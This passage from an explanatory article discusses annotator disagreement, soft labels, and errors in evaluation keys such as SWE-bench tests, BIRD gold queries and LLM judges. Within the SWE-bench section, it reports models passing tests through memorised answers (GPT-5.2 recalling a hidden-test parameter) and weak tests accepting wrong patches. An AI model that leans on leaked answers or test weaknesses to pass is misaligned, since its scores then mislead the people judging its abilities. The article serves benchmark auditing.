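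Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the splits. Nie and colleagues gave annotators an entry test, which about 40% failed for the SNLI and MNLI items, and mixed in items with an almost unanimous answer throughout to catch people who had stopped paying attention. The remaining annotators were right on about 92% of these checks. Errors at that rate could account for the seven people who thought the woman was listening to music, but not for a 50/50 split on an item with one clear answer.

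Models from 2020 were almost perfect on items where annotators largely agreed and barely better than chance on items where agreement was low. Part of this gap was unavoidable. When people are evenly divided, a few annotators can decide the majority label, and a model can't predict that from the text.

Persistent disagreement among annotators doesn't prove that both answers are right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studied sentences that leave the reader to supply an action, such as "reading" or "writing" in "she began the book". Crowd-workers disagreed heavily about what such sentences implied, although typically only one label was correct. The researchers therefore rejected soft labels for their data, but accepted that the disagreements were more than noise.

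### Predicting each annotator

A soft label gives the size of a minority but not who belongs to it. If 40% of annotators call each of two comments toxic, they may be the same people both times or entirely different ones. Cabitza and colleagues use the term strong perspectivism for keeping every annotator's labels through training and testing. (In the weak form, a project consults many people but then settles on one label.)

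Xu and Jurgens describe two ways to build a model of this kind. The first has a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. It needs many labels from each person, so it suits a small, stable team. The second represents each annotator as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model learns from that person's labels and combines with the text. Annotators who label alike end up with similar embeddings, so the model can make reasonable predictions for someone who has labeled only a few items.

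Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, belongs to the second type. As Xu and Jurgens explain, the model predicts each annotator's vote from information about the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and its members' predicted votes decide the label.

Suppose such a model predicts that 70% of people who have been harassed online would call the jail tweet toxic, and that 40% of everyone else would. If the jury mirrors a population in which one person in ten has been harassed, 43% of its votes are for "toxic", and the tweet stays up. If half of the jurors have been harassed, 55% of the votes are for "toxic", and the tweet comes down. A majority vote among annotators also depends on who votes, but the voters are whoever signed up for the work, and nobody had to choose or defend the group's composition.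 Jury learning requires someone to choose the composition and be responsible for it, but doesn't specify what it should be.

### Comparing the methods

In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) compared 14 training methods on six datasets with varied labels, using six metrics.

Some of the metrics were new and drew on fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a set partly, so that a comment can be 0.6 toxic. The standard way to measure the overlap between two fuzzy sets is to take the smaller degree of membership each time. If people split 60/40 and a model predicts 90/10, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 out of 1. Ordinary accuracy would give the model full marks because it picked the majority's answer. Applied to F1, a common score that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones, this approach yields a "soft" F1:

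soft F1 = 2 × total overlap / (total of people's memberships + total of the model's memberships).

Kurniawan and colleagues found that soft micro F1, which pools all the labels before calculating, was among the best metrics for such data. They also trained models directly on the new metrics, which was possible because these change smoothly with the prediction, but the simpler methods of training on soft labels or on annotators' separate labels did best across the metrics. It makes sense that both did well, since their losses are nearly the same. For most teams, keeping the individual labels therefore matters more than designing a special loss function.

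It is less clear whether a model trained this way treats groups more fairly. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2026), by the same team, compared training on majority labels with methods that keep the variation in labels. Keeping the variation improved fairness only under certain configurations.

The Learning with Disagreements shared task is an open competition on the same problem. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, natural language inference and whether two questions mean the same thing. For each dataset, teams could predict the soft label, individual annotators' answers, or both.

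One item from the paraphrase data shows why the organisers wanted both. Four people rated how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" matches "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average is 1.25, which is more than two points away from every rating.

The organisers also stopped using cross-entropy as a score. It is a good training loss, but a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on an item that annotators split 60/40 and 0 on a unanimous one, so a model looks worse on ambiguous items even when it is exactly right. They replaced it with distances that are always 0 for a perfect prediction. On rating scales, the distance also grows with the size of the error, so predicting 4 when the answer was 5 gives a smaller distance than predicting −5.

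The three best teams all predicted each annotator's labels first, then added up the predictions to get the soft label. The winning system, Opt-ICL, was a large language model whose prompt included as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. A much smaller model from the team twinhter did better on the paraphrase and inference data, where the same four people had labeled every item and explained their labels. All three top systems used those explanations. Predicting a label from the annotator's own explanation of it is much easier than predicting a view that nobody has yet expressed.

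The irony data, with 506 annotators, was harder. Opt-ICL predicted 28.9% of individual labels wrongly, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Most teams did beat the equivalent baseline when predicting the soft label. At least for irony, models were much better at predicting how annotators would split than at predicting which label each annotator would choose.

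### Objections to keeping the variation

Most datasets have only a few labels per item, which makes each soft label unreliable. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a majority of five random annotators will still label it "not toxic" 32% of the time. This sampling error affects majority votes at least as badly as soft labels. It does limited harm in training, because random errors in the soft labels tend to cancel out over thousands of similar items.

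Having few labels per item is more of a problem in testing than in training. If people in general would split 60/40 on an item, even a model that predicts exactly that will usually differ from the split among five annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues scored systems on the irony data by adding up the differences for each label, and by that measure the model would be off by 0.33 on average. The best system scored 0.42 on data that averaged about five labels per item, so much of its apparent error may have come from the small number of annotators. A project with a fixed budget could reasonably collect a few labels for each training item and many for each test item.

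Keeping conflicting labels may also preserve mistakes as if they were perspectives. Eva's misclick, for example, would make up a fifth of the jail tweet's soft label. Attention checks like those in ChaosNLI remove careless annotators but don't catch every slip. A better filter is to drop any label that the annotator who gave it later rejects, which is how Chew and colleagues identified errors under individual truths. But in VariErr, the source of the competition's inference data, reviewing 1,933 labels took 7,732 extra judgements, or four per label. Few projects could do this for a whole dataset, but many could do it for the test items.

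Critics also object that demographic groups predict individuals poorly. Xu and Jurgens report that models given annotators' demographics seem to learn mostly from signals about the individual annotators. They also report that the demographic traits used to describe a person to a language model explain only a small part of the variation in people's answers, and they warn against inferring an individual's view from the group's average. However, one team in the competition, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity improved a smaller model.

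When a project has annotators' past labels, they are a better guide than demographics. But every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well any system would predict a new annotator's labels. Groups can still be useful for estimating proportions. In the jury example, guessing each person's vote from their group would be wrong for 30% of people who have been harassed and 40% of the others, yet the estimated share of each group that finds the tweet toxic could be exactly right. A developer who wants to know how a decision would affect a group needs that estimate.

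Finally, many systems have to give one answer, such as whether the tweet stays up or comes down. A team that keeps the variation can still do this by applying a threshold to the predicted split. A children's forum might remove anything that at least 30% of people would find toxic, while a political forum might set the threshold at 70%. Both could use the same model, and either could change its threshold without collecting new labels. A model trained on majority labels might instead give the tweet a score of 0.97, and both forums would remove it.

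A rule of this kind suits questions about what people think, but not questions that a schema settles. If 40% of coders give a patient's record the wrong diagnosis code, the hospital should have an expert settle the code rather than train a model to be uncertain about it. It should also keep the original labels as evidence that the coding rules are hard to follow. Dawid and Skene's model is useful here too, because each record has one correct code and the estimated error rates show which coders need training.

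### Leaving out the ambiguous items

A project can also avoid the problem by dropping every item on which annotators disagree. This makes sense for a test that accepts only one answer, because when people are evenly split, marking a model wrong for siding with one half measures very little and adds noise to comparisons between models. Baig and colleagues did something similar for *TASTE*, their test of judgement about research proposals, keeping only the pairs on which a researcher had a confident and clear preference.

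Dropping the items that annotators disagree on makes the task easier and raises the score. The items that Nie and colleagues took from SNLI and MNLI because their labels split three to two make up about 15% of the sets they came from. A model that is right on 95% of the clear items and 50% of these would score about 88% on the whole set, but 95% if the divisive items were dropped. Most of the errors that the models of 2020 had in common were on items with low agreement, so dropping those items would also have hidden where the models did worst.

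A benchmark without ambiguous items can't show whether a model recognizes that a question has two readings, asks which one the user meant, or expresses suitable uncertainty. It also can't show whose judgment the model matches when people disagree. In toxicity data, the first items removed would include comments that people who have been harassed find threatening and others don't. A model could fail to match the first group's judgment on all of these comments without losing a point, even though users will still send them after release.

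With few annotators, the filter also removes the wrong items. A three-to-two vote would have removed the item about the woman with the headphones, although 93% of people turned out to agree on it. The filter can keep items that divide people, too. If the public is split 60/40 on an item, there is a 9% chance that all five annotators give the same answer and a 42% chance that at least four of them do. Nie and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a pilot study, in which they collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which the original five annotators had been unanimous. The new labels still varied, though much less than those for the divided items.

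A team that needs a clean score can report one without deleting anything. It can publish the divisive items as a separate part of the test, with all their labels, and state how many there are and how it chose them. It can score that part by comparing the model's probabilities with the split among people or, as Guerdan and colleagues propose, by accepting any answer that is correct on a reasonable reading. For safety tests, the share of items set aside is also worth publishing. If one model's outputs divide the judges on 2% of items and another's on 20%, the two scores cover different portions of the test, and the second model may look safer only because its most doubtful actions are excluded.

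## What happens when tests or reference answers are the answer key?

A project can write an answer key that a computer applies, so that people don't have to judge every output. For a programming task, the key is usually a set of tests that the model's code must pass. For a question about a database, it is a reference query whose result the model must reproduce. The computer applies the key the same way every time, which settles whether an output passed. People can still disagree about whether it should have passed, because someone had to decide what to test, and passing tests is only a proxy for usable code.

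SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known key of this kind. Its builders collected resolved issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also collected the human-written fix for each issue, called the gold patch, and the tests that came with it. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own patch. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the grader then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set passed before and should still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

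Such a key can reject a valid patch or accept a poor one, and the two errors can hide each other. Suppose a model truly fixes 60% of issues, and the tests reject 10% of its good patches and accept 15% of its bad ones. Its score is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60.

The score is exactly right, even though 12% of the issues were misgraded against the key. A second model with the same ability could score higher just because it tends to pick the function names the tests require.

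SWE-bench is prone to both errors because programmers wrote its tests to check one particular patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the programmers weren't trying to separate all correct patches from all incorrect ones.

### Two rounds of repair

OpenAI released a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen problems for unclear issues and unfair tests. Three developers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, up from 16% on the original SWE-bench. Some of that increase came from removing unfair problems, and some probably came from removing hard ones, since small bugs are easier to describe completely and so were more likely to pass the screening. Brand and Denain report that an experienced engineer could fix around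 90% of the issues that were kept in under an hour each.

By early 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified and improving slowly, so OpenAI checked what they were still failing. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Narrow tests, which require a specific implementation, affected 35.5% of the problems. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things not mentioned in the issue, and 5.1% had other faults.

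One narrow test concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user filed an issue complaining that it ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A model can make pyreverse read type hints correctly with a differently named function, or with no new function, and the test file will still stop with an import error before it checks any diagrams.

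A wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original fix resolved three issues in one function, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the model the text of only one issue. Models often fixed that issue correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken. Five engineers separately examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.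 Neither review looked at tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks it missed are not counted.

| Audit | What the reviewers examined | Judged flawed | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Brand and Denain | 40 issues that none of five leading systems solved | 14 | 5% to 10% (estimate) |
| Verified, OpenAI | 138 issues that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16% |
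| Pro, OpenAI's agents and a researcher | 286 flagged tasks | 200 | 27% |
| Pro, OpenAI's engineers | 286 flagged tasks | 249 | 34% |

"Flawed" is also a label, and reviewers can apply it differently. Brand and Denain describe an issue that mentions a bug with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. They counted it as invalid because they wanted an upper estimate, but many engineers would expect a competent colleague to handle the minutes too. OpenAI's two reviews of Pro also differed over the type of flaw. The engineers chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

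Outsiders can't examine these differences, because OpenAI published its totals but not its label for each task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with an audit trail. It would list the tests' unstated requirements and the checks for leaked answers, and give a second score on any cleaner subset. If OpenAI had published its labels, anyone could have calculated that second score for existing models.

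### When a model remembers the answer

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI had categorised as having narrow or wide tests, which should be almost impossible to pass because the issue doesn't reveal what they require. In one problem from the web framework Django, the tests need a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and guessed that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

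SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the missing name, while a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix can only guess it. Contamination, the leaking of test answers into training data, therefore helps most on problems that skill alone can't solve.

To test how much the models had already seen of the answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact wording from the issue for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to recite the change and the line numbers it affected. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. The experiment shows that the models had seen some answers,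 but not how many points of their scores came from memory. Knowing what a later version of Django contains is also partly ordinary expertise.

Something similar may have happened with SWE-Bench Pro. Not counting tasks with weak tests, the engineers judged about 25% of Pro to be broken in ways that should make a task hard to pass. If models had failed all of those tasks, no score could have exceeded about 75%, but the best was 80.3%. Memorisation isn't the only possible explanation, because a model can sometimes work out a missing detail from nearby code. In February, OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete patch from memory. But by April, Ganhotra notes, OpenAI was attaching a warning about evidence of memorisation to its own Pro score for GPT-5.5.

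### Poor patches that pass

Another Django issue is a request to change how the software passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the gold patch converts it to text first. The hidden test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that pass without the conversion but would fail on a password stored as a number.

One system strengthened a coding benchmark's tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for lines of code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. Then a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches, and whenever one passed the tests, the system generated a new test to reject it. The system also looked for patches that reach the right result by another route, and loosened any test that rejected them. Three language models voted on whether each patch was equivalent to the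 benchmark's reference patch.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on Verified, about one in five. The top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect, and *UTBoost* (2025), which also generated extra tests, found 169 wrongly passed patches in Verified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traced 36.4% of the patches it considered certainly incorrect to faulty changes that went beyond the original fix.

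Adding tests can bring back the opposite error. Yu and colleagues' summary of the password issue doesn't mention numbers, so a reviewer in OpenAI's audit might have called the new test too wide. Whether a careful programmer should have thought of numeric passwords is a judgement call, and the safeguard against unfair tests here was a vote among language models.

Researchers can also ask a project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter it, to review patches. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches that had passed the tests. The patches came from five models and covered 95 issues in three of Verified's projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and they didn't know who had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally accepted all of them.

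The researchers used that 68% as a baseline for the maintainers' pickiness:

adjusted merge rate = share of issues with an accepted patch / 0.68.

If the maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. The adjusted rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

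That gap includes patches that maintainers turned down only for their style or quality, as well as patches that didn't fix the issue or broke something else, so it doesn't measure how often the tests accept broken code. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers were equally picky about human and AI patches. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, so current models may write patches that maintainers like better.

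### How both findings can be true

The same researchers showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. A maintainer would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those issues. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, in which most of the problems were flawed.

Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose its problems. It audited the ones that o3 kept failing, and a problem with impossible tests is almost certain to be in that group. The 82 flawed problems are 59.4% of the 138 it audited but 16% of all 500. Brand and Denain's estimate for the whole benchmark is lower still, at 5% to 10%.

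The maintainers' sample was also small. One issue in 27 is 3.7%, but even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and the researchers didn't draw the patches at random. The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a problem's tests could reject a good patch, while the maintainers judged particular patches. A weaker model's patch usually fails because it is wrong, even on a problem whose tests would also reject a correct patch.

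Unfair tests can thus be uncommon in the benchmark and still account for most of the best models' failures. When GPT-4o solved a third of Verified, 82 flawed problems made up at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 81% has only 95 failures. Errors in an answer key therefore matter more as models improve, and may make a once-adequate key useless for comparing strong models.

Newer benchmarks try to make the key depend less on one programmer's solution. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), an AI agent follows experts' instructions to write tests that fit each submitted solution, so it could test a patch for pyreverse whatever its functions are called. However, different solutions are then graded with different tests, and the agent may write a weak one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code against a rubric that open-source maintainers helped to write, and gives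 zero to any solution that fails an essential criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it. Both companies sell AI products, so outside audits like those of SWE-bench would be a better guide to how reliable the keys are than the companies' own accounts.

### Questions with more than one correct query

Text-to-SQL systems turn a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. In the benchmarks BIRD and Spider, annotators wrote a gold query for each question. The usual grader runs the model's query and the gold query on the same database and compares the results, so the two queries can be written differently as long as their results match.

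This doesn't help if the question has two right answers. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, give an example from BIRD: "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?" The database records an average score for each school. In simplified form, two defensible queries are:

```
SELECT district FROM schools WHERE status = 'Active'
ORDER BY avg_reading DESC LIMIT 1;

SELECT district FROM schools WHERE status = 'Active'
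GROUP BY district ORDER BY AVG(avg_reading) DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The first query finds the school with the highest average and returns its district. The second averages the schools in each district and returns the district with the highest result. Suppose North district has two schools, with averages of 600 and 400, and South district has two, with averages of 550 and 540. The first query returns North and the second returns South. BIRD's gold query follows the first reading, so a model that answers South is marked wrong.

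Most errors in BIRD are more straightforward. In 134 of the 166 faulty items that Zhou and colleagues assembled, the gold query doesn't answer the question. One question asks for the account numbers of certain clients, and the gold query returns only one account, although several qualify. Only 14 of the faults were ambiguous questions.

To estimate the error rate for a whole benchmark, they had four language models answer every question. They then combined 44 signals, such as whether the models agreed with one another against the gold query. The method estimates how reliable each signal is from patterns of agreement, much as Dawid and Skene's does for annotators. It flagged 37.2% of the questions in BIRD's development set, the part that researchers use to test their own systems. Zhou and colleagues corrected this for the method's own mistakes, which they measured on 200 questions checked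 by hand:

true error rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

With a detection rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 9%, this gives (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09), or about 37% (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). For Spider the estimate is 27%. The BIRD figure is for a version that BIRD's team had reviewed and updated in November 2025. That version still had 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found in a random sample of the older one.

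Other audits of BIRD have reported error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define errors differently. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 items, about 27% of the development set. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of a smaller official subset, but they also counted questions that leave the answer format unclear as errors. Even under one definition, the two doctoral students who checked items for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86% of them (kappa 0.73) before two professors settled the disputes.

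### What correction does to the rankings

Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, found that 48 needed correcting, and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Systems moved five places on average. The ranking on the original 100 questions closely matched the ranking on the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order), but the ranking on the corrected questions matched it only weakly (0.32).

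CHESS's original queries had often been correct but marked wrong. On 12 of the questions it gained, Jin and Zhu had changed only the gold query, and in 11 of those cases the query CHESS wrote for the original version already matched the corrected answer. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake on two of these questions and lost credit for them once the key was corrected.

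There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the reshuffle. With 100 questions, each one is worth a percentage point, so systems with similar scores can easily swap places. Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 questions and corrected the background notes for 17, so part of the improvement came from clearer questions rather than fairer grading. Zhou and colleagues calculated how large a gap between two systems has to be before errors in the key can't explain it. For BIRD, that gap is about five points, so the top system can't be reliably separated from the next 20. They assumed that every faulty question could shift the gap by the largest possible amount, so the true threshold may be lower.

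A wrong key does further damage when developers train on it. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) had experts check about 2,500 of BIRD's training items, and 61% needed a correction. A model trained with rewards based on the corrected items was 11% to 16% more accurate on other tests than one trained on BIRD's original data. Zhu and Choi also found that comparing query results had an average false positive rate of 32.8%, because a wrong query can return the right result by luck. For example, a query that finds customers over 60 instead of over 65 returns the right result if the database has no customers aged 61 to 65. Zhu and Choi therefore added a check on whether the model's query is logically equivalent to the reference query. Jin and Zhu instead added database rows that would expose the mistake, which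 is equivalent to adding a test in SWE-bench.

For ambiguous questions, *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends checking a model's query against several acceptable ones, which is close to what Guerdan and colleagues propose for labels in general. Jin and Zhu rewrote the questions instead. One question asked which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix, without specifying a year or whether to return a name or a number. Their version covers every year and asks for the driver's ID. Rewriting makes grading fair, but it hides how a model handles ambiguity, as does dropping ambiguous items. Accepting several queries keeps those items in the test, though a model that asks what the user meant still gets no credit.

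## Can a language model supply the labels?

Judging whether a chatbot's reply is toxic or helpful takes a person or a model, because no test suite or reference query can show it. People are slow and expensive, so many teams use a judge model. The team usually starts by having several people rate a small sample. It takes the majority's answer on each item as the gold label, has the judge model rate the same items, and counts how often the two match. If they match often enough, the judge rates everything else, which may be thousands of items that no person ever reads.

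Passing this check shows that the judge reproduces most of the majority's answers on items like those in the sample. As with *TASTE*, a judge that copies people's mistakes scores higher than one that avoids them. The match rate also doesn't show which kind of errors the judge makes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are toxic. One judge misses 50 of them and flags 50 harmless replies, while another finds all 100 and flags 100 harmless ones. Both match the gold labels 90% of the time, but the first flags 10% of replies, which is the correct share, and the second flags 20%. The first is better for estimating how common toxicity is, and the second for catching every toxic reply.

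*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that judges' answers can change with the wording of the prompt or the position of a response. Most evaluations still treat the judge's answers as ground truth, or rely on informal fixes such as combining the answers to several prompts.

### When two ratings are both reasonable

For some items the gold label is doubtful. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) apply their idea of task indeterminacy to checking judges. They use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. Most projects use forced-choice ratings, where the rater has to pick one option, rather than response-set ratings, where the rater picks every option that could reasonably apply. Ben, who called the jail tweet "not toxic", might have ticked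 both options if the form had let him.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), breaks forced-choice ratings down into three parts. Each rater has a stable view, which is the set of options they would consistently accept if they worked carefully. They may report a different set by mistake, as Eva did. Finally, a rater who accepts several options has to choose one of them. For a single item, this gives

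O = F(Eθ*).

Here θ* is the share of raters who hold each stable view, and E contains the probabilities that a rater who holds one view mistakenly reports another. F contains the probabilities that a rater picks each option from a reported set, and O is the resulting share of forced-choice answers for each option.

Suppose raters are asked whether a comment is toxic, and none of them makes a mistake. Thirty percent accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no", and 40% accept both. If those who accept both split evenly, the share of "yes" answers is 30% + (0.5 × 40%) = 50%. A judge model could have the same 30/30/40 split over repeated runs but always output "no" when it treats both answers as acceptable. Its "yes" rate would be 30%, so it would look wrong when compared with the raters. A second judge that never treats both answers as acceptable, but outputs "yes" in half its runs, would match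 the raters' 50% and look perfect.

| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Answer "yes" when forced to choose | Accept "yes" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| First judge | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Second judge | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

This difference can change moderation decisions. If a filter removes comments that at least 60% of people would accept as toxic, it should remove this one. It would do so with the first judge's response sets but not with the second's.

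The team can't detect the problem from forced-choice data, however much it collects. The data provide only one number, the share of "yes" answers, but describing the three groups of raters takes two independent shares, so many different combinations of views fit the same answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, forced-choice answers reveal people's views only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the permitted options cover every combination a rater might accept.

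### Choosing a judge

Guerdan and colleagues measured the practical effect of this on 11 existing rating tasks, using nine commercial models as judges. The tasks included rating the toxicity of comments, rating the fluency of summaries, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each measure of agreement with people, they took the highest-ranked judge and tested how well it filtered outputs or estimated how common a property is. Standard validation with forced-choice ratings picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

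That figure is the largest loss they found, and it depends on a simulation. As the earlier version explains, the datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many people would have accepted a second answer. They set a fixed share of those who gave the negative answer, such as "not toxic", who would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis with different shares. When the share was below roughly 20% to 30%, a team could do almost as well by comparing the full spread of people's forced choices with the judge's. Matching majority votes did worse even at low shares.

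The evidence about the judge models is more direct because the researchers could ask each model for both kinds of rating. On the fluency of summaries, a model that had given the negative answer would also accept the positive one an estimated 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. These differences are too large for all the models to be resolving unclear items the way people do. Several of the models are now old, but a better model would still have to choose between two reasonable answers if it could give only one.

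Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying the task fully where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters always to use it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing the share of people who accept each option with the judge's share. They measure the gap by summing the squared differences over the options. For the comment above, the gap is 0 for the first judge and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for the second.

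A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small number of items, then use them to estimate how people turn views into choices. In the simulations, one or two hundred of these paired ratings worked nearly as well as knowing the true pattern. If a team has only forced choices and can't collect more data, it should at least compare the full spread of answers, not just the majority answer. Response sets take raters more effort. Raters may also differ in how readily they call an answer "reasonable", and the simulations don't account for this.

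### When model-written labels change a study's conclusion

Social scientists use language models to label tweets, news stories and survey answers, then test hypotheses on the results. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how often the conclusions change when a model replaces the human annotators. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

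For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on the model's labels. A difference counted as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The table shows how often the two tests led to different conclusions.

| Source of the labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
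|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

(The overall risk is the sum of the three error rates divided by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.)

Accurate labels can still lead to such errors, because a few mistakes concentrated in one group can create a false difference between groups. Suppose researchers compare 1,000 tweets that mention Trump with 1,000 that don't, and 20% of each group criticise content moderation. A model labels the second group perfectly but wrongly marks 50 extra tweets in the first as critical, perhaps because it associates the name with the topic. Its labels are 97.5% correct, but they put criticism at 25% in the first group and 20% in the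 second, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Baumann and colleagues found that on one real task, a model with an F1 score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion in half the cases.

The freedom to choose a model and a prompt makes it easy to manipulate results deliberately. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases, and in 69.7% when only the seven best models were used. Other combinations would almost always have given the right answer, so a reader who sees only one published combination can't tell whether its result is right. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

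These error rates are calculated as if the human labels contained no mistakes. Some of the "wrong" conclusions concern differences close to the 5% threshold, where labels from a second group of annotators might also have changed the result. But when the researchers kept only 1,000 human labels and discarded the rest, the overall risk was about 20%, entirely because the sample was smaller. Labeling the whole dataset with GPT-4o therefore carried a higher risk than discarding most of the human labels.

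Baumann and colleagues also removed items on which annotators disagreed, which probably lowered the error rates. This also weakens their finding that models were no safer on tasks where people agreed more, because the remaining labels agreed perfectly on many of the tasks, leaving little variation to study. However, models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer mistakes. Larger models did better in the study, although the gains shrank with size. Moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the risk for Llama models by 13.7 percentage points, and moving from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by another 5.

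### What a few human labels can repair

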